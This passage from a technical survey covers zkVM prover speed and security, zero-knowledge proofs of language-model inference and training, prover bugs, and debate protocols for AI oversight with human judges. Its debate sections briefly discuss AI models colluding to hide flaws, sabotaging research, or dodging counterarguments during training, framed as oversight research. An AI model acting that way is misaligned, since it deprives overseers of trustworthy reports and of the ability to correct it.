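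The provers have become fast enough for this. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) reports that the time to prove a block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds within nine months, while the cost fell by a factor of 45. By then, zkVMs could prove 99% of blocks in under 10 seconds on the Ethereum Foundation's target hardware. In an October 2026 trial on one of Ethereum's test networks, where a new block arrives every 12 seconds, the zkVM OpenVM took six to seven seconds per block, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026). The trial produced more than 36,000 proofs on 16 RTX 5090 graphics cards, eight for each of two versions of the software that executes blocks. The network's validators still re-executed every block.

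Security has lagged behind speed. In July 2025, the Ethereum Foundation (2025) asked for 128 bits of security, with 100 bits acceptable at first. But many zkVMs relied on the proximity conjecture that failed later that year. Kadianakis writes that an advertised 100 bits might really be 80, in which case an attack would take about a million times less work. The foundation therefore added an intermediate target of 100 *provable* bits and proofs of at most 600 kilobytes by the end of May 2026, and released a calculator, soundcalc, so that all teams would use the same formulas. For the end-of-year target of 128 bits, *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) also requires a security proof for the whole architecture, because each team combines its many circuits by recursion in its own way, and a mistake in combining them could make the system insecure even if each circuit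 is secure.

The prover can make the proof much shorter by sending a second proof, based on elliptic curves, that it has verified the first. In the portfolio example, this shrinks the proof from 222,668 bytes to 260. However, the second proof commonly uses BN254, the curve that the Ethereum Foundation advised people in December 2026 to treat as insecure. An attacker who can forge the second proof can get a false claim accepted, however secure the first proof system is.

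### Can a short proof replace a long Lean check?

A verifier could in principle check a 4-kilobyte proof that nanoda had accepted the Riemann proof, instead of running nanoda on the whole exported file. In 2024, *zkPi*, by Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, gave the first succinct proofs of Lean theorems. Its circuit handles a restricted version of Lean's logic. The prover writes out the tree of elementary inferences that a checker would find, so the circuit only has to check each one. On an eight-core machine, the system produced succinct proofs for 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library within four and a half minutes each, but for only 14.1% of those in Mathlib.

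Wang and colleagues' zkVM version handles all of Lean. The compressed proof is about 4 kilobytes for any theorem, because the last step always uses the same circuit, with 27.6 million constraints. That step took 14 to 17 minutes in each of three tests. For a long Lean proof, most of the time would go into proving that the checker ran correctly.

Nobody seems to have produced such a proof for the Riemann hypothesis, because proving would take too long to be worthwhile. Nanoda's direct check took up to 133,000 thread-seconds. With a slowdown of 10,000 to 46,000, proving that run would take roughly 40 to 200 years on a machine like the one in the tests. A large cluster of graphics cards could do it much faster, since the prover can split the work, but the direct check already takes little computation. *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking* (Molnár, 2026) reports that compiling the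 shorter version of the proof, comparing the statements and running the checkers seven times took 3 hours 47 minutes in total on eight cores of a desktop workstation. An outsider who used a succinct proof instead would save those hours but would have to trust a zkVM and its cryptography as well as the checker.

### Matrix products, tables and rounding

Running a large neural network inside a zkVM would be hopelessly slow, so researchers build special proof systems for the operations that networks use. Most of the arithmetic is in matrix products, and sum-check is very good at proving these. Write A, B and C for the low-degree extensions of three matrices. If the third matrix is the product of the first two, then

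C(x, y) = Σ A(x, b) · B(b, y),

where the sum runs over all labels b of the columns of the first matrix. The verifier picks random x and y, and the prover uses sum-check to prove that one value.

For a text of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) and a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, multiplying the matrices takes about 34 billion multiplications. The sum for a single random point has only 4,096 terms, and the prover can prepare it with about 25 million multiplications, less than a thousandth as many. As in Freivalds' test, the random point mixes all the entries, so the prover doesn't have to prove each one separately. Sum-check leaves one claim about the layer's input, which the next step of the protocol handles, and one about the weights. The prover proves the claim about the weights by opening a commitment to them. It needs to compute this commitment only once per model.

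Rounding takes more care. Suppose the prover stores 1.37 and 2.45 as the whole numbers 137 and 245. Their product, 33,565, now stands for 3.3565 and has too many digits. The prover supplies the rounded value 336 and the remainder −35, and the verifier checks that

33,565 = 100 × 336 − 35.

The verifier must also check that the remainder lies between −50 and 49. Otherwise the prover could claim that 1.37 × 2.45 is 5.00, with a remainder of −16,435.

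Range checks like this one use a *lookup*, a proof that every number in a long list occurs in a fixed table. Lookups also handle the functions that networks apply between matrix products, which have no convenient low-degree formula. The table then contains every permitted input together with its output, and a random number chosen by the verifier merges each pair into one value. Suppose the layer uses the values a₁, a₂ and so on, and the table contains t₁, t₂ and so on. The prover says how often the layer uses each table entry, and proves that

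Σ 1/(γ − aᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(γ − tⱼ)

at a random point γ, where mⱼ is the number of times that tⱼ occurs. If the layer uses a value that is not in the table, the left side has a term that nothing on the right can cancel, so the two sides are different functions and agree at very few points. (The field has to be large enough that the counts don't wrap around to zero.)

A 16-bit input needs a table with 65,536 entries, but a 32-bit input would need one with over four billion. The prover can avoid such a large table for the exponential function, which language models use heavily. Since e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b, the prover can split the input into a high part and a low part, look up each in a small table and multiply the results.

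### From small networks to language models

In 2021, zkCNN could prove in about a minute and a half that an image-recognition network with 15 million parameters had produced a given answer. zkLLM, which Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published in 2024, was the first system to handle language models with billions of parameters. They reported proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove one pass through Llama-2-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, and that the proof is 183 kilobytes and takes 2.4 seconds to verify. A graphics card can do the pass itself in well under a second. In 2025, zkGPT reduced the proving time for GPT-2, which is more than fifty times smaller than Llama-2-7B, to under 25 seconds.

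If zkLLM's proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with a trillion active parameters would take about 15 hours. But the prover doesn't have to repeat the proof for every word of an answer, because one pass over the prompt and the finished answer gives the model's predictions at every position. If the provider picks words at random from those predictions, as is usual, the claim being proved must also cover the random numbers. Otherwise the provider could keep redrawing them until it got an answer it liked.

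In *NanoZK* (2026), the prover runs the network and commits to the values that pass from each layer to the next. Separate machines can then prove all the layers at the same time. Each proof must match the commitments to its layer's input and output, which stops a cheating prover from joining layers from different runs. The proofs take about 6.9 kilobytes per layer, or 83 kilobytes for a twelve-layer network. These sizes are for models up to 768 numbers wide, like the smallest GPT-2, whereas Llama-2-7B is 4,096 wide.

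The lightweight protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* gives up most of the guarantee for speed. The prover commits to all the intermediate values with a Merkle tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then opens only the neurons along a path through the network, with their weights. The verifier recomputes those neurons in 12 milliseconds from about 3.4 megabytes of data. This can expose a prover that runs a different model, because most of the values will be wrong. A prover that changes only a few neurons will probably go undetected, because the protocol does not spread a small error across the whole record of the computation, as a low-degree extension does.

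### Proofs of training

A proof of training must cover many passes through the network, each followed by a change to the weights. Kaizen, a system from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image network with 10 million parameters and batches of 16 images. It merged the steps recursively, which kept the final proof at 1.6 megabytes however long the training lasted. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters and train for hundreds of thousands of steps on much bigger batches, so proving a whole run this way is far from practical.

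*zkLLMPoT* proves a narrower statement about language models. The public part is the model's architecture, the training objective, some evaluation texts, a commitment to the released weights and a claimed number. The weights and intermediate values stay secret. The statement can also compare the released weights with an earlier checkpoint. An auditor can learn how the model scores on the chosen texts, or how that score changed. This is much less than a record of every training step, and it doesn't show which other texts the developer trained on.

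### What a customer or an inspector learns

A proof of inference shows that the model behind a particular commitment produces this output from this input, but not that the output is true. The proof is just as easy to produce when the model has learned something false or been trained to deceive. It also covers a rounded version of the network, while the customer's answer may have come from the floating-point version.

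The commitment is useful only if the verifier knows something about the model behind it. A customer who pays for an expensive model may worry that the provider sometimes uses a cheaper one. If the provider publishes one commitment and proves its benchmark results against it, later proofs against the same commitment show that the customer's answers come from the same model. An inspector could likewise test a model once and later confirm that the company still runs it, without holding the weights. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) mentions two systems that prove the results of an audit directly: ZkAudit, for computations on secret models and training data, and OATH, for the fairness of a model's decisions.

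An inspector who is allowed to see the weights can rerun the model on a random sample of answers. Rerunning takes about as much computation as producing the original answer, while proving takes hundreds of times as much. If a provider used a cheaper model for 10% of its answers, rerunning 50 randomly chosen answers would miss this with a probability of about 0.5%. The comparison has to allow for small rounding differences between machines, and sampling gives no assurance about an important answer that wasn't rerun.

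Trusted hardware is the main alternative to a proof when the weights must stay secret. The chip runs the model in a protected area and signs a statement of which program and weights it used. On recent graphics cards this usually slows a language model by less than 10%. Chiesa and colleagues point out that whoever signs the answers sees the queries, and must be trusted to sign only genuine answers and keep the key private. This is hard to guarantee because the provider usually has the chip in its own building. In 2025, researchers used a method called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from up-to-date Intel server processors. They needed physical access and equipment that cost under $1,000. A signed statement is probably good enough when the provider has little to gain from cheating. A government that suspects another government of tampering with the chips would have more reason to pay for a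 proof.

### Bugs in the provers

All these guarantees assume that the software matches the theory. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a critical bug that an AI auditor, zkao, found in the pairing library of OpenVM, a zkVM. People confirmed that a prover could use the bug to forge any pairing equation, so a program that used the library to check signatures or other proofs could accept false ones. OpenVM's own proof system was sound, and version 1.6.0 fixed the library.

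The mistake is similar to leaving out the range check on a remainder. To test a pairing equation, software normally calculates a number f, raises it to an enormous fixed power, and checks that the result is 1. Proving that multiplication takes a lot of computation, so the library accepts a shortcut from the prover. In a small example modulo 13 with a fixed power of 4, f⁴ is 1 exactly when f is a cube, so the prover can show that 5 passes by supplying 7, because 7³ = 5. The real shortcut also lets the prover multiply f by a scaling factor, provided that the factor becomes 1 when raised to the fixed power. OpenVM's library didn't check this condition. In the example, f = 2 should fail, because 2⁴ = 3. But without the check, the prover can multiply 2 by 7 to get 14, which is 1 modulo 13 and therefore a cube, so 2 passes.

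Sometimes a zkVM correctly proves the run of a program that has a bug. In March 2026, Google announced a faster quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography and, instead of revealing the algorithm, published a zero-knowledge proof that it had one. Wang and colleagues recount how the security firm Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's checking program to make a valid proof that it had an even better algorithm, which did not exist.

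### Machine-checked provers

Formal verification could rule out many of these mistakes, but people can also get the theorem statements wrong. Succinct, the company behind SP1, announced in October 2025 that Lean proofs covered 62 of its zkVM's instructions. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, counts complete and correct proofs for 51. Because of a copying error, the theorem for one instruction assumed that the same value was both 0 and 1, so it was true whatever the instruction did. Other theorems compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the rule for loading one. An AI-assisted audit found both problems.

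A standard set of tests revealed a bug that the proofs did not cover. One jump instruction must set the last bit of its target address to zero. SP1 left this out, so its prover crashed on some valid programs. The bug broke completeness but did not let anyone prove a false statement, and Succinct has fixed it. The Lean theorems also treat each instruction separately, and assume that the tables connecting the instructions to each other and to memory work correctly.

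Other teams are verifying the layers underneath. *ArkLib* is a Lean library of machine-checked security proofs for protocols including sum-check, FRI and WHIR. The company Math Inc. used its AI system Gauss to write all the statements and proofs in *Certifying the FRI protocol*. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) connect such theorems to real software with tools that translate production Rust code into Lean. AI provers then show that the code matches its mathematical specification. Lean checks every proof, but people still have to make sure that the translation and the specification are right. Developers also test zkVMs with zkvmBlast, described in ZK/SEC Quarterly's *Introducing zkvmBlast*, by running the same programs on different zkVMs and looking for disagreements.

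On 3 November 2026, Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation announced the first end-to-end formal verification of leanVM, according to 品傳媒's *以太坊leanVM完成形式化驗證 後量子轉型目標提前至2028年底* (2026). leanVM is a very small zkVM that mainly combines hash-based signatures, each about 3,000 bytes, into one short proof, at more than 1,000 signatures a second. The foundation is also funding a three-year, $20 million programme to verify the much larger zkVMs that would prove whole Ethereum blocks.

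## What goes wrong when the computation consults a person or a database?

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that drafts a legal contract thousands of sentences long. Every passage has to be right, because a single misplaced comma can cost a company or a government millions of dollars. Only human judgement can settle whether a passage is right, but paying lawyers to read the whole contract would cost far too much just to grade one training example. A proof of inference would show which model wrote the contract, but not whether the contract is good.

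Complexity theorists model the judge as an *external oracle*, a black-box function that takes a question and returns an answer, usually yes or no. The rest of the computation is an ordinary program, and each question to the judge is one *oracle call*. The same model covers a database, a web search or a sensor. The prover can make oracle calls too, and in practice an AI model answers them by predicting what people would say. The verifier's calls go to real people, so it should make as few as possible.

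### A black box has no polynomial

Sum-check ends with the verifier evaluating a polynomial at a random point. For a formula, the verifier can do this by working through the ANDs, ORs and NOTs, but an oracle call has none. Suppose two bits x and y select one of four versions of a clause, and O(x, y) is 1 if the judge accepts that version. Sum-check may leave the verifier needing the value of O at x = 5 and y = 9. The judge can't supply this value, because versions exist only where x and y are each 0 or 1.

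The low-degree extension of the judge's answers does have a value there, namely

32·O(0, 0) − 40·O(1, 0) − 36·O(0, 1) + 45·O(1, 1).

But this value depends on all four answers. If each question were 40 bits long, the verifier would need about a trillion judgements to calculate one value. The prover could supply the value instead, but sum-check can only reduce the prover's claim to another claim about the same extension.

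The prover could also write down every answer the program received and prove the rest of the run with an ordinary IOP. The IOP works because the rest of the run is ordinary computation. But the prover attributes a long list of answers to the judge, and the verifier can't check them without asking the judge.

A result *relativizes* if it still holds when all parties can call any external oracle. IP = PSPACE, MIP = NEXP and the PCP theorem do not relativize. In the 1980s, theorists knew of an oracle relative to which a prover can't always show that a formula has no solution. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) reports that this led many of them to believe that interactive proofs couldn't do it without the oracle either. The protocols of 1989 avoided this obstacle by using the formula's internal structure.

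### One changed answer

No protocol can solve this problem in general. Take a program that asks a judge a million yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. Suppose it is odd, and the honest prover convinces the verifier of this with probability at least 2/3. If the judge's answer to one question changes, the number of yeses becomes even and the claim becomes false, but a cheating prover can still send exactly what the honest prover would have sent before the change. The verifier can detect this only if it asks the judge that question.

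If the verifier makes 1,000 oracle calls, it asks at least one of the million questions with probability at most 0.1%. If the judge's opinion changes on that question, the verifier still accepts with probability above 66%. To bring the soundness error down to 1/3, it would have to ask each question with probability at least 1/3, which means about 333,000 calls on average. This holds whether the prover sends short messages, a PCP or the strings of an IOP, because an encoding that spreads an error in the prover's own record over the whole string still can't make a change in one of the judge's opinions show up in the others.

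Chang and colleagues used this parity problem to show that, for a randomly chosen oracle, IP is smaller than PSPACE with probability 1. Their program queries the oracle on all 2ⁿ strings of length n. It needs very little memory because it can query them one at a time and keep a single running bit, but a polynomial-time verifier can query only a tiny fraction of them. The result also holds for several provers that can't communicate.

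Chiesa and Liu (2020) later showed, in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, that no PCP or IOP works for all t-step programs that call a random oracle if the verifier's running time grows more slowly than t. They also considered claims that a witness exists, such as the claim that for some t-bit string w, the oracle answers 0 to t questions, each containing all of w. To check this claim, the verifier must read on the order of t symbols of the proof, even if it may make far more than t oracle calls.

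Chiesa and Liu were interested in hash functions rather than people. If PCPs worked for programs that call a hash function as a black box, the work needed to produce a proof wouldn't depend on how complicated the hash function is. Their results are strong evidence that designers have to put the hash function's steps into the circuit, which gives them good reason to look for hash functions with small circuits.

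These results concern proofs, but *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024; ROM stands for random oracle model) extends them to arguments, where the cheating prover has limited computing power. Such a prover can still work out what the honest prover would have sent before the change. It runs the honest prover's program and supplies the old answer whenever the program makes the query whose answer was changed, which takes little more work than being honest. The verifier of an argument therefore also needs on the order of t oracle calls, whether or not the argument is interactive.

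The contract has the same problem as the parity program. Suppose it is acceptable only if the judge approves all 10,000 of its sentences. If they are all fine, replacing any one of them with a bad sentence would make the contract unacceptable, so a verifier checking that it is acceptable has to ask about at least a third of them. Checking the opposite claim, that the contract is *not* acceptable, takes only one oracle call, because the prover can point to a bad sentence.

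### Does every useful result have to relativize?

In 2025, the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, proposed that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Chen et al. and Guan et al. both quote this proposal to motivate their work. One reason for the requirement is that the final verifiers are people, and nobody can write a person down as a circuit. Guan et al. add that nobody knows what future AI systems will be able to do.

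The rule is too strong if taken literally. Proofs of inference don't relativize, but an inspector could use them to confirm that a company still runs the model that passed a safety test. That claim involves no human judgement. The institute presented the rule as a heuristic, and meant it for settings where the verifiers are people or something like them.

The rule is also too strong for many databases. If someone trustworthy publishes the root of a Merkle tree for a snapshot of the database, every lookup can come with a path of hashes that the program checks itself. The lookups are then ordinary computation that a SNARG can cover. Chen and colleagues give another exception, an argument that needs only one oracle call if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Any fixed table has a low-degree extension that could serve as this oracle, but someone the verifier trusts has to compute its values.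 A live website that may change between two lookups is more like a human judge.

The rule seems right to me for human judgement itself. A protocol has to treat the judge as a black box, and the impossibility results mean it also needs a further assumption. One option is to cover only *robust* computations, whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the judge's answers change. Debate instead relies on an assumption about the provers.

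### Two provers who disagree

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems defend different answers to a question in front of a human judge. Each tries to win by exposing the other's mistakes. The two systems act as competing provers, and the verifier is the rule for deciding who won, which may include asking the judge a few questions.

Competition between the provers gets around the impossibility results. If two provers are only prevented from communicating, both might continue as if the judge's answer had never changed. In a debate, the second prover wins if the first loses, and it can name the question whose answer changed.

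The parity program shows how a dispute shrinks to a single oracle call. Suppose the judge would answer eight questions yes, no, yes, yes, no, yes, no, no. There are four yeses, but prover A claims the number is odd. In each round, A must state whether each half of the disputed questions contains an odd or even number of yeses, and the two statements must be consistent with A's previous claim. Prover B then picks the half it considers wrong.

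| Disputed questions | A's claim | A's statements about the halves | Half that B picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Odd | 1 to 4 odd, 5 to 8 even | 5 to 8 (really odd) |
| 5 to 8 | Even | 5 and 6 odd, 7 and 8 odd | 7 and 8 (really even) |
| 7 and 8 | Odd | 7 yes, 8 no | 7 (really no) |

The verifier asks the judge question 7, gets the answer no, and declares B the winner. A could have lied about different halves, but if a claim is false, at least one of the two statements supporting it must be false. If A is honest, all its statements are true and B loses whichever half it picks. With a million questions, the debate takes 20 rounds, and the verifier still makes only one oracle call.

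Debate can settle every claim in PSPACE, and this result does relativize. As in Shamir's theorem, the claim becomes a quantified formula. The prover who says the formula is true chooses the values for "there exists", and the other prover chooses those for "for all". If the formula is true, the first prover can make it come out true whatever the second chooses, and otherwise the second can prevent this. Once every variable has been set to 0 or 1, the verifier evaluates the formula itself, calling the oracle wherever the formula does. The protocol uses no finite field, so no one asks the judge about version (5, 9). Like interactive proofs, debate can't settle claims outside PSPACE.

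A result about competing provers doesn't automatically relativize. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied competing provers in 1997, but they used algebraic methods to reduce the number of rounds, and those methods fail when the computation can consult an oracle.

### How much human judgement a debate needs

The 2018 result assumes the honest prover has unlimited computing power. To win, an honest AI model might therefore have to search through all possible solutions, which no real model can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed this assumption with *doubly-efficient debate*. The honest prover does little more work than solving the problem takes, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

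Their first protocol works much like the parity debate. A states what the program's memory contained halfway through the run, B disputes the first or the second half, and they repeat this on the disputed half until a single step is left. For a run of a trillion steps, this takes about 40 rounds. The verifier then checks the last step, which may be an oracle call. The verifier has to handle descriptions of the whole memory, so its running time is proportional to S log T for a program that uses memory S and runs for T steps. In the single-prover protocol of Reingold and colleagues, which can't handle an oracle, the verifier's running time grows as S².

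The second protocol adds *cross-examination*, which lets the verifier and the provers question separate copies of each prover. A writes out the whole record of the run, B names one step, and the verifier reads only the few symbols that affect that step. Since the copies don't know what the others have been asked, A can't adjust its record to suit the question. To get a separate copy of a language model, it's enough to delete the earlier messages before asking. For the contract, A's record would be an argument that every sentence is correct, B would object to one sentence, and a lawyer would read that one. If the provers have unlimited power, cross-examination extends the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP.

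People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which the judge's answers are random. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and the program must exclude clearly flawed studies. Prover A might claim that three quarters of people would find a flaw in a certain study. Each prover contributes a random number, and the sum decides whether the program continues with "flawed" or "not flawed", so neither can choose the outcome. If B objects to the estimate, the verifier asks many people about that study. A wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

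The work a protocol requires depends on K, which measures how much the final result can change when the judge's probabilities change slightly. K is about 1 for the average of many people's answers, but can be as large as n for the parity of n answers. This table compares the protocols, ignoring constant factors, where l is the length of one question to the judge.

| Protocol | Honest prover's time | Verifier's time | Human judgements |
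|---|---|---|---|
| Debate of 2018 | Unlimited | Polynomial in the input's length | Up to a power of T |
| Halving | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Cross-examination | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Cross-examination, random answers | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

A constant number of judgements can still be large. In the version with random answers, when K = 1, the verifier has to estimate a probability to within 1/600. By the paper's formula, settling one objection then takes about 20 million judgements. A tighter analysis would probably bring this down a lot, and the paper's own Lean formalization uses different constants. The theorem shows that the number doesn't grow with T, but it doesn't show this for parity, because K² may be larger than T.

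### One honest and able prover

If neither prover points out the bad sentence, the verifier accepts a bad contract. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when we don't know whether we can trust any model.

Supporters reply that neither model has to be inherently truthful. If one can win only when the other loses, each gains by exposing the other's lies, so honesty should be the best strategy for both. This argument assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as the 2018 proposal acknowledged. Doubly-efficient debate proves a version of this assumption for computations whose steps people could check. It also answers most of the objection about equal abilities, because the honest prover only needs to be able to run the computation and predict the judge's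 answers.

But predicting the judge may be hard. If B wrongly expects the judge to reject a sentence, it will object to a correct step and lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough. The reply about incentives also depends on both models trying to win. Two copies of one model might both prefer that a certain kind of flaw stay hidden.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer could make the case that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company won't sabotage the work. The case requires, among other things, evidence that the models aren't deliberately avoiding good counterarguments during training to keep training from reinforcing those counterarguments. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get this evidence reliably, and they concluded that no one could yet make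 a strong case of this kind.

### Arguments that hide their flaw

An honest prover may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime because no smaller number above 1 divides it. Only possible divisors of up to 300 digits need to be considered. B runs a standard test, which quickly shows that the number is not prime but reveals nothing about its factors. A then splits its claim into two statements, that there is no divisor in the lower half of the range and that there is none in the upper half. At least one of these statements is false, but B can't tell which.

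If B picked the false half about 1,000 times in a row, it would in effect have found a factor, and no one has published a practical way to do that for well-chosen numbers of this size. If B guesses, its chance of success is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A doesn't know the factors either, but it can construct the argument without knowing where the flaw is. The debate looks the same to the judge as it would if the number were prime. In this example B could present its own test as a counterargument, but sometimes the honest side has no short argument.

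This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. Doubly-efficient debate avoids it by requiring A to write out every step of a computation that B can also run. B compares their records and finds the first difference. A record of trying all divisors of up to 300 digits would be far too long to write, so A couldn't use the argument above. But the guarantee covers only claims for which the models can produce a complete record that people could, in principle, check.

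*Prover-estimator debate*, a 2025 protocol, is meant to cover more. Buhl and colleagues, who based their safety case on it, describe a prover, Alice, who breaks her argument into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, who gives a probability that each is true. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. In the example, he could say that the factor is equally likely to be in either half, and Alice, who doesn't know where it is, couldn't give a better estimate. The rewards are meant to make hiding a flaw a losing strategy.

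The protocol assumes *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion much. An argument that needs all of a million subclaims to be true isn't stable. If each has a one in a million chance of being false, independently of the rest, the chance that they are all true is only 37%. Buhl and colleagues point out that when stability fails, the protocol gives no answer rather than a false one. But the protocol would be useless for many questions if important arguments often have this form, as they do when one bad sentence can ruin a contract.

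### When the judge is wrong

All these theorems take the judge's answers as correct by definition. A debate establishes the result that the full computation would give with this judge, which may differ from the truth. Asking many people deals with random mistakes, but it doesn't help if most people make the same mistake, for instance because a clause looks harmless but has an unexpected legal effect.

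Even if such mistakes are rare on average, a dishonest prover can try to steer the debate towards them. Suppose people misjudge 1% of the sentences they normally see. The dishonest prover can try to build its case so that every false step is one of those sentences. The honest prover finds the false step and objects, the verifier makes its single oracle call, and the judge gives the wrong answer. Each such error matters more when a protocol uses fewer judgements.

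One proposed remedy is to let B overrule the judge on a small fraction ε of all possible questions, which B must choose in advance. With unlimited computing power on both sides, A can then win only if its argument would survive errors in any such set of answers. It is hard to decide which questions ε should be a fraction of. If it is a fraction of the questions people normally face, trained debaters may end up asking strange questions that are a tiny part of that total, and the judge could be wrong about all of them. If it is a fraction of the questions that debates actually lead to, someone has to measure how often people get those wrong, which is hard without a better source of answers. The safety case of Buhl and colleagues lists good human input as an assumption. It limits the agent to technical questions about AI research, partly because people should have fewer systematic biases there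 than on questions of value.

### Experiments with debaters

Most experiments have used reading comprehension. The debaters can see a long article and the judge can't, and each debater defends an answer by quoting short passages. In studies from 2023 and 2024, with both people and language models as debaters, judges gave more accurate answers after such debates. Buhl and colleagues reviewed this work in May 2025 and found that the benefit had not carried over to settings where the judge knew as much, or nearly as much, as the debaters.

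The missing result matters more for the theory, because the theorems concern a judge who can look at any part of the evidence but can't work through all of it. When the article is hidden, a debater can help just by revealing a decisive quotation.

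## Can one untrusted AI system prove claims that depend on human judgement?

Debate needs a second model that finds the first one's mistakes. In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Chen and colleagues looked for protocols that work with a single untrusted model. No such protocol can cover every computation that consults a judge, because one changed answer may reverse the result. Their main protocols therefore cover only robust computations.

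### Spot checks

A computation is *ε-robust* if changing up to a fraction ε of its oracle answers never changes its output. Suppose a program sends a judge 1,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs "yes" if more than half of the answers are yes. If 800 are yes, changing 299 of them to no still leaves 501, so the program is 0.299-robust on this input. If only 501 are yes, changing one of them to no changes the output.

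Now suppose a prover claims a false output and lists the answers that supposedly led to it. If at most a fraction ε of them were wrong, the program would still have produced the true output, so more than a fraction ε must be wrong. A verifier who puts one random question from the list to the judge finds a wrong answer with probability above ε, and t random questions all miss with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. About 1/ε questions are enough for a good chance of finding one. If ε = 0.3 and the verifier wants an error of at most 2⁻⁴¹, t must be at least

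41 × ln 2 / −ln 0.7 ≈ 79.7,

so 80 questions are enough, whether the program asked a thousand or a billion.

In many programs, later questions depend on earlier answers, so one lie can change every question after it. Chen and colleagues count an answer as wrong only if it is wrong for the question the program actually asks. An early lie therefore counts once, however many later questions it changes.

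Spot checks alone don't prove the claim. The verifier must also know that the prover fixed the list before learning which entries the verifier would pick, and that the program produces the claimed output from these answers.

### Fixing the answers level by level

If the program chooses all its questions in advance, the protocol goes as follows:

1. The prover runs the program and records every question and answer.
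2. The two parties run an interactive proof of proximity for the claim that the program, using the recorded answers, produces the claimed output. This is an ordinary computation, since the record replaces the judge. At the end, the verifier knows which entries it needs, on the order of 1/ε of them.
3. The prover sends those entries, and the verifier puts each question to the judge and compares the answers.
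4. The two parties run GKR to check that the program would have asked these questions.

Steps 3 and 4 force the prover to send entries of the true record. If the claimed output is false, the true record is ε-far from every record that would produce that output, and a proof of proximity detects this distance.

If later questions depend on earlier answers, step 4 doesn't work, because GKR can't handle the judge. Suppose there are two levels of questions. If the verifier asked for another proof of proximity for the second-level questions, it would show only that they follow from *some* list close to the true first-level answers. The prover could choose one of the many such lists to suit the entries the verifier asked for.

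Chen and colleagues therefore have the prover first send a *checksum* of each level, designed so that any two different lists close to the true one have different checksums. If "close" means at most one changed entry, two numbers are enough: the sum of the entries, and the sum of each entry times its position. Two such lists differ in at most two positions i and j, by amounts a and b. Their checksums match only if a + b = 0 and ia + jb = 0, which forces a and b to be zero. To allow for r changed entries, a checksum based on the Reed-Solomon code needs 2r numbers.

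Each proof of proximity now also covers the checksums. The verifier works down from the output to the first level, where the questions depend only on the input and GKR can check them. The soundness proof starts at the first level, where the checksum leaves only one possible list. That list determines the second-level questions, and so on up to the output.

### What the protocols cost

The table gives the resources needed for an input of length n and a circuit of depth D that makes ℓ oracle calls in d levels. It leaves out logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the security level and the length of a question.

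| Computation | Sound against | Verifier's time | Oracle calls | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions chosen in advance | Any prover | εℓD + 1/ε + n | 1/ε | D |
| Robust, d levels of questions | Any prover | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | d/ε | dD |
| Robust, any number of levels | Provers with bounded computing power | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | Constant |
| Any, with a low-degree oracle | Provers with bounded computing power | n | 1 | Logarithmic |

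The proofs in the first two rows can take the verifier a long time. With a million questions, a depth of 100 and ε = 0.3, the term εℓD is 30 million. The verifier can reduce this by using a smaller ε, since a 0.3-robust computation is also 0.0001-robust. With ε = 0.0001, εℓD and 1/ε are both 10,000, but the number of oracle calls is also 10,000.

The argument in the third row avoids this trade-off. The prover commits to the whole record with a Merkle tree and uses Kilian's protocol to prove that the committed answers lead to the claimed output. The verifier then opens 2/ε random entries and asks the judge those questions. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the probability that the sample contains none of them is at most 1/e², or about 14%, and repeating the check reduces it further.

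The protocol in the last row doesn't need robustness. It assumes the oracle is a low-degree polynomial P that the verifier can query at any point of a finite field. The prover commits to a polynomial G whose value at i is the i-th question, and to F(z) = P(G(z)), whose value at i is the i-th answer. The prover also proves that the program accepts with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random u, gets G(u) and F(u) from the prover, and makes one oracle call to check that P(G(u)) = F(u).

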